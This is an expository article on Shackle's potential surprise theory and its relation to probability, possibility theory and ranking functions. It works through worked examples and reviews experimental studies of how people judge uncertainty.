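# Potential surprise, possibility theory and ranking functions: representing uncertainty without probabilities

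## Decisions that can be made only once, and the case against giving them probabilities

Potential surprise theory, possibility theory and ranking theory are formal methods for representing uncertainty without probabilities. The English economist G. L. S. Shackle (1903–1992) devised potential surprise theory in the 1940s because he thought probabilities were a poor guide for anyone who has to make a large decision once and then live with the result. Possibility theory grew out of engineering and computer science in the 1970s, and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced ranking functions in the 1980s. The theories have nearly the same structure, although their inventors worked separately. In each, a person grades outcomes by how possible they seem or how firmly she disbelieves them, and she can give the same top grade to several mutually exclusive outcomes. She cannot do this with probabilities,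 because any confidence she gives to one outcome must be taken from the others.

Shackle objected to a method of making decisions that most economists and statisticians still teach, and his own theory is hard to understand without knowing that method.

### Probability and expected utility

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 attached to an outcome. If a list of outcomes is exhaustive (one of them must happen) and exclusive (no two can happen together), their probabilities sum to 1. Probabilities are also additive, meaning that the probability of "A or B", for exclusive A and B, is the probability of A plus the probability of B. A fair die has a probability of 1/6 of showing a one and 1/6 of showing a two, so it has a probability of 1/3 of showing one or the other. Kwak, in *A critical reinterpretation of Shacklean decision theory*, distinguishes the two properties and calls the fixed total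 of 1 "distributivity", because the chooser has a single unit of certainty to divide among the outcomes. Shackle objects mostly to the fixed total.

Probabilities have two main readings. On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in a long series that turn out a certain way. For example, a fair die will show a one in about a sixth of many throws. Shackle (1970), in *Expectation, Enterprise and Profit*, gives two ways to find such a number: carrying out the series and counting, or finding a symmetry, like that of a well-made die, that favours no face. On the subjective reading, a probability is one person's degree of confidence, so two doctors may give the same patient different chances of recovery without either making an arithmetical mistake.

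Probabilities guide choice through expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the chooser's own lights. For an option *a* and possible states of the world *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the expected utility is

EU(*a*) = p(*s*₁) × u(*a*, *s*₁) + p(*s*₂) × u(*a*, *s*₂) + …

and the rule is to take the option with the highest total. Take a concert organiser who values a dry outdoor concert at 1, a rained-out one at 0 and an indoor one at 0.6. If she puts the probability of dry weather at 0.7, she should go outdoors, because 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, which is more than 0.6. She will never receive the 0.7, of course. The concert will be worth 1 to her or it will be worth nothing, and Shackle's discontent begins with that gap between the average and the event.

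### Knight, Keynes and Shackle

Other economists before him had doubted that such sums suit business decisions. In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for situations where people can calculate the chances, from a symmetry or from records of similar cases. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unlike any others to allow this. James Derbyshire (2017), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, quotes Knight as insisting that uncertainty is "radically distinct from the familiar notion of Risk". John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction in a 1937 article. He did not consider roulette uncertain, but he did consider the prospect of a European war uncertain, as well as the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead. On these matters he saw "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

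Shackle's parents could not afford to support him through university, so he worked as a bank clerk and then as a teacher, and took a London degree in his own time. He began a doctorate under Friedrich Hayek at the London School of Economics, changed its subject to Keynes's *General Theory*, finished in 1937, and later held a chair at Liverpool until 1969. Latsis (2015), in *Shackle on Time, Uncertainty and Process*, describes him as a student of Hayek and follower of Keynes whom historians have struggled to place in either camp. Latsis traces Shackle's early books to a question Keynes had left open, which was how investors can decide about a future they cannot calculate and still regard themselves as rational.

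### Repeating, pooling and the crucial decision

Shackle opens his argument with a paradox: "Probability is knowledge whose meaning depends on ignorance." Nobody would need a probability for the throw of a die at 8.45 on a certain morning if they knew which face would come up. Yet a table of frequencies is knowledge, and often very reliable knowledge. He resolves the paradox by distinguishing the single throw, whose result the thrower doesn't know, from the series of throws, about which the thrower is well informed.

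He calls a whole series of throws a *divisible* experiment, since it breaks down into many trials of the same kind, and a single throw a non-divisible one. Probability is knowledge about a divisible experiment. If a long run of throws came out far from the calculated proportions, we would suspect the die or our own reasoning. Shackle thinks a probability for a single throw is closer to a racing tipster's choice of horse, since nobody has to revise what they know about the world when the horse loses. In *Human Action*, the economist Ludwig von Mises illustrates the same gap with a surgeon who says that thirty of every hundred patients die under a certain operation. A patient who asks whether those thirty have already died has misunderstood, because the figure describes the class of patients and doesn't settle what will happen to him.

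Some single events can be joined into a series, and Shackle calls these events *seriable*. For a householder, a ruinous fire is a non-divisible experiment, and long odds against it are little comfort because it could still happen to him. An insurer holds thousands of fire policies, and the number of claims per thousand changes only slowly, so the householder's single case becomes part of a divisible experiment for the insurer. The householder pays a small, certain sum to remove the possibility of a total loss.

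Shackle next considers a firm deciding whether to build a new kind of plant. The plant uses a new technique, costs a large part of what the firm owns, and can be built perhaps once in twenty years. No record exists of even a few comparable cases. Even if one did, Shackle doubts that an average over other firms would mean much to a firm with a single attempt. His encyclopedia article *Economic Expectations* adds that a record would go out of date while the firm was relying on it, because taxes, fashions, politics and technology all change. For the record to be useful, someone would have to be able to set up this type of business enough times before those conditions changed.

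The plant is also close to what Shackle calls a *crucial* experiment, a decision that permanently alters the conditions in which the chooser made it. Once rivals have seen a new technique work, they can copy it, and ignorance or distrust of it will no longer hold them back. Success may lead the firm to expand greatly and failure may ruin it, and the firm cannot later switch from one outcome to the other. Battles, elections and negotiations belong to the same class. Derbyshire adds the weapons programmes of the Cold War, where choosing one system provoked an enemy to build another and so changed the strategic position on which the choice was based. Besides using up an opportunity, a crucial decision removes some possibilities, such as surprising one's competitors, and creates others, such as a competitor's improved copy.

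Shackle admits that repetition might be a matter of degree, since no two throws of a die take place in exactly the same conditions either. He also admits that a very large firm (he imagines one with about £1,000 million of assets) might pool many different investments much as an insurer pools fire risks, and that an experiment can be crucial for one person or firm but ordinary for a large group of them. These concessions leave it unclear which decisions belong to the class. Latsis reports Shackle's later view that *every* choice shifts the bounds of what is possible. If so, buying lunch differs from building the plant only in how much it shifts them.

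The decision to build the plant is rare, novel, irreversible and large relative to what the firm owns. Shackle seldom separates these features, but the replies to him depend on which one is supposed to rule out assigning probabilities.

### The delayed quarantine of 2020

The most detailed recent attempt to find a crucial experiment in public policy is Derbyshire's (2026) *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, which interprets the United Kingdom's early response to Covid-19 as one. When the virus arrived in early 2020, the government tried to model its spread before imposing a strict quarantine. The models underestimated transmission, and critics say that waiting for them delayed the quarantine by two weeks. Derbyshire cites an estimate that a quarantine one week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives. He infers from the exponential growth of infections that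 the full delay may have caused many more than 50,000 deaths, though this extrapolation is rougher than the estimate it starts from.

He considers the delay itself the crucial decision. The government did impose a quarantine two weeks later, but by then the delay had removed the possibility of containing the virus with little harm, altered other possibilities and added new ones. He thinks that attention to the best and worst outcomes, which Shackle's theory calls for, might have led to an immediate quarantine.

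The case shows clearly how waiting can be irreversible, but it is weaker as evidence against probability. By Derbyshire's own account, the modellers worked from poor early estimates of transmission, and a probabilistic analysis that allowed for this would also have favoured acting quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cases double every three days or every six, with equal probability. Over two weeks they multiply by about 25 or about 5, an average of 15. A planner who ignored the uncertainty and used the middle growth rate, a doubling every four days, would prepare for a factor of 11. The decision was also not quite unique. Many governments faced the same choice within a few weeks of one another, so an observer of all of them could treat Britain's crucial experiment as one of a series.

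### The subjectivist reply

*Logical, psychological, and normative theories of choice under uncertainty* (Callahan, 2015), a blog post about a book on Shackle, separates three questions about any theory of choice: whether its mathematics is sound, whether people should use it, and whether they actually reason that way. Some of what Shackle says, for example about what comforts a policyholder, bears mainly on the third question. His opponents addressed the first two, and they had a strong answer.

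Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy, working in the 1920s and 1930s, and the American statistician Leonard Savage, in the 1950s, treated probability as a feature of a person's preferences. Their approach gives a unique event a probability without any repetition, real or imagined. Suppose an investor can choose between two tickets for the same prize. One pays if her new plant succeeds, and the other pays if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. She prefers the plant ticket when the urn holds 50 red balls, prefers the urn ticket when it holds 70, and is indifferent when it holds 60. Her probability for the plant's success is then 0.60. Shackle had asked what a subjective probability could mean if it did not refer to some imagined series of trials. In this approach, it summarises which gambles a person would take over which others.

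A similar answer covers the average. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among options satisfy certain conditions of consistency, she chooses *as if* she had probabilities and utilities and were maximising expected utility. The theorem applies to a single choice as much as to a thousand, since it makes no prediction that her results will approach the average. (Whether a rational person must satisfy the conditions, and whether clever bettors can exploit her if she does not, is a separate dispute.)

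Large stakes do not defeat the rule either. Shackle is right that a one in a hundred chance of ruin is no comfort to the person ruined, but expected utility can allow for that, because losing most of one's money may reduce utility far more than gaining the same sum would raise it. Suppose a householder has £100,000 and a 0.01 probability of losing £90,000, and his utility is the base-10 logarithm of his wealth, so that each tenfold fall in wealth lowers it by one unit. Uninsured, his expected utility is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 4 = 4.990. If he pays £1,200 for full cover, he has £98,800 for certain, which gives 4.995. He should insure, even though his average loss without cover is only £900, because the utilities already reflect his dread of the worst case.

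Another reply, from pooling, takes Shackle's own concession further. People make many decisions only once, about houses, jobs, operations and marriages, and the results can average out even if the decisions don't resemble one another. If someone makes a hundred unrelated decisions, each with a probability of 0.6 of gaining one unit of whatever she values and 0.4 of losing one, she can expect to end up 20 units ahead. The probability that she ends up behind is below 2 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for a single decision. This averaging requires largely independent outcomes and stakes of similar size. It fails when one stake is much larger than the rest or when a loss would end the series, as is often the case with crucial decisions. A subjectivist can accept this limit, because Savage's argument for expected utility does not depend on pooling.

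Shackle's case therefore fails if it rests on uniqueness alone. Even the frequency reading can handle some unique events fairly easily. Someone who stakes her life savings on one spin of a roulette wheel acts once and irreversibly, but she can still work out the odds from the wheel's symmetry.

Shackle was slow to answer these replies. Zappia and Basili (2005), in *Shackle versus Savage*, examined his papers in Cambridge and the published debates of the 1950s, and concluded that he did not fully understand his critics, who included Kenneth Arrow, or develop their suggestions. By 1970 he had identified the disagreement more precisely. He wrote that he objected to the "distributional character" of subjective probability, not to its subjectiveness.

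### Outcomes that nobody can list in advance

Of Shackle's arguments, only his objection to dividing a fixed total among outcomes still holds. To make probabilities sum to 1, a chooser needs a list of everything that can happen, and Shackle questioned whether she is entitled to assume, when she decides, that she has thought of everything. If she may think of another possibility tomorrow, she is wrong to spread the whole total over today's list as if it were complete. She can add a catch-all item, "something not on the list", which Shackle called the residual hypothesis, but then she has to choose a probability for it. And when she later gives a new possibility its own probability, she must lower some of the probabilities she has already assigned, even if she has learned nothing that counts against the old outcomes. Ramsey's and Savage's methods do not remove the difficulty, because subjective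 probabilities must sum to 1 just as frequencies do.

Adra (2025), in *Making Decisions When Outcomes are Irreducible*, illustrates the problem with the smartphone. Even someone with detailed knowledge of the existing technology and consumer habits could not have predicted its final form or effects, because no one could see the consequences of the capacitive touchscreen, the interface redesigns or the App Store until each had arrived.

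One defence of probability is that an analyst can give a number to a single event and ignore the alternatives. Derbyshire half accepts this ("That may be so") but answers that the number still reflects only present knowledge. This answer is not very strong, since Shackle's degrees of surprise are also judgements made on present evidence. A better answer is that ignoring the alternatives moves the missing knowledge from the probabilities into the utilities. If the analyst gives "the plant succeeds" a probability of 0.60, she gives "the plant does not succeed" 0.40, and these two outcomes are exhaustive whatever is discovered later. But to calculate an expected utility, she must also say how bad it would be for the plant not to succeed, which could mean anything from a modest loss to consequences that nobody has described.

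Shackle also argued the point mathematically, but less successfully. He treated each possible course of events as a function of time, which makes for more courses of events than there are real numbers, and asked how they could then be assigned real-numbered probabilities. But different courses of events can share the same probability, including zero, and mathematicians have defined probabilities over families of functions since Norbert Wiener's work on random motion in the 1920s. The real obstacle is that we don't know which courses of events are possible, however many there are.

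This objection does not apply to every unrepeatable decision, and it applies to some repeated ones. A roulette player who bets only once can still list every outcome, whereas a laboratory that starts a new project every month may never be able to list everything its projects could lead to. The problem is still most characteristic of crucial decisions, because they create new possibilities, which are the hardest for the chooser to list in advance.

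### The release example

We can compare the theories using an invented decision in which a public agency must either release mosquitoes carrying a genetic change or never release them. The change stops the insects from transmitting a disease. It is designed to pass to nearly all their offspring instead of the usual half, so that it spreads through the wild population by itself. Once released, the insects cannot be recalled, and if the change spreads, the unmodified population that the agency started with no longer exists. The decision is therefore crucial in Shackle's sense. The agency could pool the results of many small, contained trials, but a single release that spreads by itself gives it only one result.

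The agency distinguishes four outcomes of releasing the mosquitoes. The change may work as intended (W), fade out of the population after some generations (F), or harm other species (H), or something may happen that the agency has not described (R, for residual). All the numbers below are invented for this example and are not estimates for real mosquitoes.

| Outcome of releasing | Probability | Utility | Probability × utility |
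|---|---|---|---|
| W: works | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| F: fades out | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| H: harms other species | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| R: something unlisted | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.75 |

Holding off is worth 0.45 for certain, which on this scale means the agency is indifferent between holding off and a lottery with a 0.45 probability of W and a 0.55 probability of H. A release that fades out is worth slightly more than no release, because the agency learns something from it. The 0 for R is a convention for rules that need a number there. It treats an outcome that nobody has described as being as bad as H, although such an outcome could be harmless or even welcome.

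Releasing has an expected utility of 0.75 against 0.45 for holding off, so an agency that follows the standard rule releases the mosquitoes. A subjectivist accepts the calculation because it follows from the confidence and values that the agency's scientists have stated. Shackle would first question the 0.05 assigned to R. The scientists can defend the figures for W, F and H with laboratory results, models of inheritance and the ecology of the region, but none of that evidence is about R. If they move probability from W to R and keep the other figures, holding off has the higher expected utility once the probability of R exceeds 0.35.

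## Potential surprise: measuring disbelief instead of belief

Shackle measured disbelief instead of belief. A person can disbelieve in as many outcomes as she likes, so she does not have to divide a fixed total among them. To measure her disbelief in an outcome, she imagines that it has happened, with her present view of the world unchanged, and judges how surprised she would be. Derbyshire describes this as a judgement about obstacles. An outcome gets zero if she sees no obstacles to it, and the maximum if she sees so many that she thinks it impossible. Shackle calls the surprise "potential" because she judges it beforehand, from what she knows then. She may have learned enough to expect the outcome by the time it happens.

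### The rules for surprise and belief

Shackle set out the theory in 1961 as nine postulates and eight theorems. In modern notation, y(A) is the potential surprise of a hypothesis A, where a hypothesis is any suggested answer to a question. Potential surprise ranges from 0 to a maximum. Shackle left the value of this maximum open, and Spohn (2017) sets it at 1 in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*.

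If a list of rival hypotheses is exhaustive, at least one of them must have zero surprise. The chooser is certain that something on the list is true, so she cannot coherently find obstacles in front of every item. Several items can have zero surprise, or all of them, and sometimes only the residual hypothesis does. For "or", the rule is

y(A or B) = min{y(A), y(B)}

so a hypothesis that could come true in several ways is as surprising as the least surprising of them. Since A and not-A together make an exhaustive list, one of the two must have zero surprise:

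min{y(A), y(not-A)} = 0

Nobody can therefore be surprised both by the prospect of rain tomorrow and by the prospect of no rain. The degree of belief in A is the degree of disbelief in not-A, y(not-A), which is the surprise the chooser would feel if A proved false.

In the release example, suppose the agency's scientists assign a surprise of 0 to the change working (W), 0.2 to it fading out (F), 0.7 to it harming other species (H) and 0.4 to an unlisted outcome (R). The rules then determine the degrees for every combination of these outcomes.

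| Hypothesis | Surprise if true | Surprise if false (degree of belief) |
|---|---|---|
| W: works | 0 | 0.2 |
| F: fades out | 0.2 | 0 |
| H: harms other species | 0.7 | 0 |
| R: something unlisted | 0.4 | 0 |
| W or F | 0 | 0.4 |
| Not H | 0 | 0.7 |

The scientists believe only to degree 0.2 that the change will work, because it would not work if F happened, and F would surprise them only to that degree. They believe to degree 0.7 that the release will not harm other species. If a new study raised the surprise of harm (H) to 0.9, they would not have to adjust the degrees for W, F or R. If they used probabilities instead, they would have to move any probability they took from H to other outcomes.

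The table also shows why Shackle treated a degree of belief as a pair of numbers. An outcome can have zero surprise without anybody believing in it. If the scientists lowered the surprise of F to 0, W would still have zero surprise, but they would no longer believe in it, because they would see no obstacle to F, its main rival. It also follows that nobody can believe two rival hypotheses at once, because believing either one requires some surprise at the other.

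### Joint hypotheses and later changes of mind

The rule for "and" has to allow for connections between hypotheses. A coin landing heads and the same coin landing tails on one throw are each unsurprising, but together they are impossible. Shackle therefore uses the surprise that B would have if A proved true, written here as y(B if A), and takes the larger of two degrees:

y(A and B) = max{y(A), y(B if A)}

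If A has no bearing on B, the potential surprise of A and B together is the larger of their separate degrees of surprise.

Shackle combines the two rules to answer a second question whose answer depends on the first. Suppose the agency also wonders whether the legislature will ban further releases. A ban would have surprise 0.6 if the change works, 0.1 if it fades out, 0 if it harms other species and 0.3 if something unlisted happens. For each route to a ban, the scientists take the larger of the surprise of the outcome and the surprise of a ban after it. This gives 0.6 for W, 0.2 for F, 0.7 for H and 0.4 for R. A ban could come by any of these routes, so its surprise is the smallest of the four numbers, 0.2.

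His last theorem is that anyone who now finds a hypothesis surprising to some degree must also be surprised at the prospect that the answer to another question will lower that degree. At least one answer to the other question has zero surprise. For any such answer, the larger number in the pair is the surprise of the hypothesis if the answer is true. The present degree is the smallest of all the larger numbers, so it cannot exceed this one. Unsurprising news can therefore strengthen a disbelief or leave it unchanged, but cannot weaken it. The same reasoning proves the slightly stronger result that news which weakens a disbelief must be at least as surprising as the disbelieved hypothesis. In the example, W is the only unsurprising outcome, and it would raise the surprise of a ban from 0.2 to 0.6. Only F and H would lower it, and their own degrees, 0.2 and 0.7, are no lower than the ban's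 present 0.2.

Probabilities obey a looser rule. The average of a person's possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely she is to reach each one, must equal her present probability, but she can still think it quite likely that the probability will rise. The difference matters when evidence arrives in small pieces. A doctor might give an illness a probability of 0.1 and order a test that comes back positive for 90 per cent of ill patients and 40 per cent of healthy ones. Almost half of her patients will test positive, and the probability for each of them will rise to 0.2. If one patient tests positive ten times in independent tests, the probability exceeds 0.99. If the doctor instead uses Shackle's rules, gives the illness surprise 0.3, and is not at all surprised by a false alarm, then by the rule for "and", ten false alarms in a row are no more surprising than one. Her disbelief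 in the illness is therefore the same after ten positive tests as it was before the first.

Spohn notes that Shackle tried several versions of the rule for "and" without settling on one. Shackle considered adding the degrees but rejected it; Spohn's ranking functions later did add them. Addition would let small surprises accumulate, but it would not help this doctor, whose false alarms all have zero surprise.

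### Ignorance and the splitting of outcomes

Shackle's rules have a clearer advantage when a person has no evidence. If the agency knew nothing about what a release would do, it could give zero surprise to W, F, H and R. Its degree of belief in each outcome would then be zero, and so would its degree of belief that the outcome would not happen.

Probabilities cannot express this state as directly. In *A Functional Representation of Potential Surprise Ordering*, Kwak takes from Shackle the argument that a person who knows nothing should find each outcome exactly as plausible as its failure. Each outcome would then need a probability of 0.5, but the probabilities of four exclusive outcomes would sum to 2. Kwak adds that a probability of zero does not work either, because it expresses knowledge that the outcome will not happen, which a lack of evidence does not provide.

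The traditional solution is to give every outcome the same probability, but the result depends on how finely someone divides the list. With four outcomes, H has a probability of 0.25. If the scientists split H into harm to fish and harm to birds, each of the five outcomes gets 0.2, and the probability of harm rises to 0.4 although nobody has learned anything about fish or birds. With potential surprise, each kind of harm has a surprise of zero, and so does "harm to fish or birds".

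How the outcomes are divided can even change the decision. With the utilities from the release example and equal probabilities for W, F, H and R, releasing has an expected utility of 0.375, below the 0.45 for holding off. If the agency's report combines H and R under the single heading "goes wrong", each of the three outcomes has a probability of one third. Releasing then has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agency should go ahead.

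A subjectivist can fairly reply that the rules of probability don't require equal probabilities. She can give harm a probability of 0.25 and, if someone splits it into two possibilities, give each 0.125. This is coherent, and it leaves the total probability of harm unchanged. But she then has to explain why she started with that list of four, and her answer must draw on knowledge that a completely ignorant person doesn't have. The argument therefore shows that equal probabilities don't represent complete ignorance, but it doesn't show that a person with some evidence should avoid probabilities.

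Surprise has a corresponding weakness. Someone who has thrown a die ten thousand times and found it fair will give zero surprise to each of the six faces, and so will someone who has never seen the die and suspects that it is loaded, although only the first person has evidence of the odds. Surprise also cannot distinguish an outcome that happens 60 per cent of the time from one that happens 20 per cent of the time if neither would surprise anyone. Shackle can say that such frequencies do not exist for crucial decisions, but the mosquito scientists have frequencies from their contained trials and would have to discard part of what they know.

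### Objections to the scale and to the rule for "or"

Shackle thought people could measure surprise on a ratio scale, on which one degree of surprise can be twice as great as another. His method was to count the smallest differences in imagined surprise that a person can notice. Spohn finds this procedure rudimentary and compares it to David Hume's treatment of beliefs as stronger or weaker feelings. In Spohn's view, Shackle's numbers only rank degrees of surprise.

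The rules only require hypotheses to be ranked by how surprising they would be. In Kwak's reconstruction, a person compares hypotheses in pairs and says which would surprise her more, and the numbers only represent her ranking. The rules take the larger or smaller of two degrees, so the distance between them doesn't matter. The agency could replace 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 with 0.01, 0.02 and 0.9 without changing any conclusion about which hypotheses are more or less surprising. It needs a unit of surprise when it wants to weigh a degree of surprise against the size of a gain or loss, or to combine the judgements of two biologists who may mean different things by 0.4.

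Treating potential surprise as a feeling causes trouble because feelings of surprise respond to patterns. Ten heads in a row would startle most people, while a particular jumble of five heads and five tails would not, although each sequence has a 1 in 1,024 chance with a fair coin. If surprise instead measures the obstacles to an outcome, ten heads should get the same degree as the jumble. Shackle moves between these two readings. The second is easier to defend, but he then has to explain what makes one obstacle larger than another.

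The rule for "or" matters more, because so much of the theory depends on it. One half, that "A or B" cannot be more surprising than A, is beyond dispute, since whatever makes A true also makes "A or B" true. The other half is contentious. It says that an "or" statement can never be less surprising than its least surprising part, however many alternatives someone adds. Spohn points out that Shackle argued at length against being surprised by both A and not-A, but hardly argued for this stronger rule.

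A lottery shows a drawback of Shackle's rule. Suppose a fair draw has 1,000 tickets, and a ticket holder would be surprised to degree 0.9 if any given ticket won. By the rule, she should also be surprised to degree 0.9 that any ticket wins at all, which is absurd because one must win. To avoid this, she must assign zero surprise to at least one ticket and, since she has no reason to favour any of them, to all 1,000. She then has to say that she would not be surprised at all to win.

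The rule seems more plausible when stated in terms of belief. Because belief in a hypothesis is surprise at its opposite, the rule for "or" means that a person believes "A and B" exactly as firmly as whichever of the two she believes less firmly. Someone who believes that the keys are in the car and that the car is in the garage also believes that the keys are in the garage, without multiplying any probabilities. Spohn considers this a basic requirement of rational belief. It reasonably describes how people use the things they take as settled, but the lottery shows that it cannot also describe how they treat chances. Under the rule, someone who believed of each ticket that it would lose would have to believe that they would all lose.

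### Levi and Cohen: surprise as a guide to what to accept

In *Potential surprise*, the American philosopher Isaac Levi (1984) concludes that Shackle's theory deserves philosophers' attention, but that its most interesting use is not the one Shackle intended. Levi separates deciding what to do from deciding what to believe. At any moment an inquirer takes some things as settled, which leaves certain possibilities open. She assigns probabilities to these possibilities and uses them to decide what to do. Degrees of surprise help her decide which possibilities to rule out, and so what else to take as settled.

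In a simple version of the rule Levi proposed in 1967, an inquirer with *n* possible answers rejects every answer whose probability is below *q*/*n* and accepts that the truth is among the rest. The number *q*, between 0 and 1, measures her boldness, and a bolder inquirer rejects more answers. The surprise of an answer is 1 minus the value of *q* above which she rejects it, or zero if she never does. With the probabilities given earlier for the release (0.60 for W, 0.30 for F, and 0.05 each for H and R), the scientists reject H and R once *q* exceeds 0.2, because 0.05 is then below *q*/4. Both outcomes therefore get surprise 0.8. The scientists never reject W or F, so those outcomes get zero.

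Levi's approach answers both of the main objections to Shackle. The degrees no longer depend on anyone's feelings, and the rule for "or" has a reason behind it, since an inquirer rejects "F or H" only when she is bold enough to reject F and H separately. But the inquirer must begin with probabilities, so the approach is no use to someone who doubts that she has them. The degrees also depend once more on how the outcomes are listed, which is the kind of problem that Shackle's theory avoids. If the scientists combine H and R into one outcome, they have three answers instead of four and begin to reject F when *q* exceeds 0.9, so the surprise of F rises from 0 to 0.1.

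The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen arrived at much the same rules in 1970 without drawing on Shackle. He called his measure "Baconian" probability, after Francis Bacon, and ordinary probability "Pascalian". Cohen grades a hypothesis by the tests it has passed. A claim that the modified mosquitoes do not harm fish gains one grade by passing trials in still water, another by passing them at different temperatures, and so on through a series of factors that might make it false. The grades therefore have a public basis that Shackle's feelings of surprise lack, although scientists may still disagree about which tests belong in the series and in what order.

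Cohen applied his measure to courts. Suppose a claimant in a civil case must prove two independent points, and the evidence gives each a probability of 0.7. The probability of both is 0.49, so a judge who required more than 0.5 for the whole case would dismiss it, even though each point meets that standard. On Cohen's rule, the whole case is as strong as its weaker point, so the claimant wins. This is closer to how lawyers reason, but if the figures of 0.7 are accurate frequencies, a court that follows the rule will decide about 51% of such cases wrongly. As with the doctor's ten tests, the rule doesn't account for how doubts accumulate, because it takes the weakest point instead of multiplying.

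### Experiments on human judgement

The most direct way to test whether people actually reason by these rules is to ask them for degrees of surprise and see which rules their answers obey. The economists J. L. Ford and Sudip Ghose began with a preliminary experiment on Shackle's axioms. In *The Primitive Uncertainty Construct* (1998), they then used experiments to compare possibility, potential surprise, probability and belief as candidates for the basic way people represent uncertainty.

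Go and Anderson (2024), in *Behavioural and theoretical support for ranking theory as an alternative model*, ran five experiments with students at the University of Waterloo. They were testing ranking functions, but these have the same rules for "or" and "not" as Shackle's theory, so the results are relevant to both. In the first two experiments, 168 students online and 63 in a laboratory rated how surprising they found statements on subjects such as September temperatures in Boston, using any number from zero (not surprising) to infinity (impossible). They then filled in a grid of 100 cells to show how common they thought each outcome was, so the experimenters could infer probabilities without asking for them directly. Higher surprise ratings went with lower probabilities along a roughly logarithmic curve. But the probabilities for outcomes rated zero covered the whole range from 0 to 1,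 which fits Shackle's view that an unsurprising outcome need not be likely.

The evidence that people follow Shackle's rules is mixed. In the third experiment, 200 students rated both their belief and their disbelief in each statement, and most obeyed the rule that a statement and its opposite cannot both be surprising. In the fifth experiment, Go and Anderson told 291 students about an urn with 30 red balls and 60 balls that were black or yellow in unknown proportions, and asked how surprising it would be to draw red, black, "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". These statements form two pairs of opposites, so Shackle's rules require at least half of all the ratings to be zero, but the median rating was 4. Many students probably gave positive surprise to both members of a pair, perhaps because they treated the scale as a measure of improbability.

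The same experiment included bets on the urn. People often prefer to bet on red over black, and on "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities supports both preferences, as Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961. In the first round of bets, 48.8 per cent of the students showed both preferences, and 31.3 per cent did so in at least three of the four rounds. Only 8.6 per cent gave surprise ratings with the same pattern. Go and Anderson conclude that ratings reveal people's beliefs better than bets do. But a student who typed the same number for every statement could not produce the pattern, so part of the difference may arise because it is easy to give equal ratings.

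Ties also complicate the fourth experiment, in which 201 students played hide-and-seek against computer opponents. When an opponent chose evenly among three rooms, 115 responses given as surprise ratings matched the equal chances, compared with 66 given as probabilities. A student rating surprise can match equal chances by giving all three rooms the same rating, whatever it is, while a student giving probabilities has to assign each room a third.

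In 2003, Éric Raufaste and colleagues reported four experiments on possibility theory, whose degrees convert directly into degrees of surprise. They concluded that people's judgements, including those of expert radiologists, came closer to the rules of possibility theory than to those of probability. Since possibility theory shares Shackle's rule for "or", this is indirect evidence for his theory too.

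Other experimenters have asked people for probabilities and checked whether Shackle's rule for "and" explains the answers. They study the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In the best-known case, from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1983, people read about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most ranked "bank teller and feminist" as more likely than "bank teller".

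Fisk and Pidgeon (1998), in *Conditional probabilities, potential surprise, and the conjunction fallacy*, tested Tversky and Kahneman's account against Shackle's rule in two experiments with 12 scenarios. They asked when a person's estimate of B, given A, has the most influence on her estimate of "A and B". Tversky and Kahneman's account implies that the influence is greatest when A makes B more likely. Under Shackle's rule, "A and B" is as surprising as the more surprising of its two parts, A and B given A. B given A will tend to be the more surprising part when A makes B less likely, so the rule implies that its influence is greatest then. When A makes B more likely, A itself will usually be more surprising, and B will hardly matter. In all 12 scenarios the influence was greater when A made B less likely, as Shackle's rule implies.

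This tests the rule, because the two accounts make opposite predictions, but it does not test the whole theory. The rule also does not explain the fallacy. Under Shackle's rules, "bank teller and feminist" can be as surprising as "bank teller" but never less surprising, so people who commit the fallacy break his rules as well as those of probability.

Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2019) propose in *An account of subjective probability judgment for joint events* that most people estimate the probability of "A and B" by starting from the less likely part and moving up or down almost at random, and estimate "A or B" in the same way from the more likely part. Without the random movement, these would be Shackle's two rules in terms of probability. People will commit the conjunction fallacy whenever they move upwards in estimating "A and B".

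Two studies, the first with 80 participants, supported the proposal. Part of this support is weak because, as Fisk and colleagues acknowledge, the less likely event also has the most influence on the correct answer for "and". Their other finding is stronger evidence. Under the rules of probability, "A or B" always exceeds A by the same amount as B exceeds "A and B". For example, if A has a probability of 0.7, B has 0.2 and both together have 0.15, then "A or B" has 0.75, and both gaps are 0.05. In people's estimates, the two gaps were unrelated. This result is relevant to Shackle's theory but does not test it, because no participant gave a degree of surprise.

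Another recent experiment is even further from testing Shackle's theory. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025), Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues reported a controlled trial with 264 English-speaking graduates recruited online. Participants saw the current number of monthly Covid-19 deaths in England (2,989) and the median price of a house in the United Kingdom (£264,244). Each figure came with a diagram of what might drive it, and each participant saw a simple diagram for one topic and a complex one for the other. They then gave a high and a low value for each figure at a future date. One group gave "surprising" values, another "plausible" values and a third "probable" values. The table gives the average distance between the high and low values.

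| Wording | Deaths, simple diagram | Deaths, complex diagram | House price, simple diagram | House price, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | 39,935 | 10,120 | £174,251 | £212,619 |
| Plausible | 4,032 | 10,739 | £100,123 | £82,857 |
| Probable | 5,123 | 5,172 | £66,413 | £85,378 |

The word "surprising" had a large and consistent effect for house prices, but its effect for deaths is doubtful. A few enormous guesses dominate the average of 39,935 deaths, and the standard deviation is about three times that average. With the complex diagram, the "plausible" group also gave a slightly wider range than the "surprising" group. Derbyshire and colleagues report a p-value of 0.030 for the difference between the two groups on deaths, but this is one-sided, and the two-sided value would be about 0.06. The complexity of the diagrams had no significant effect on either topic.

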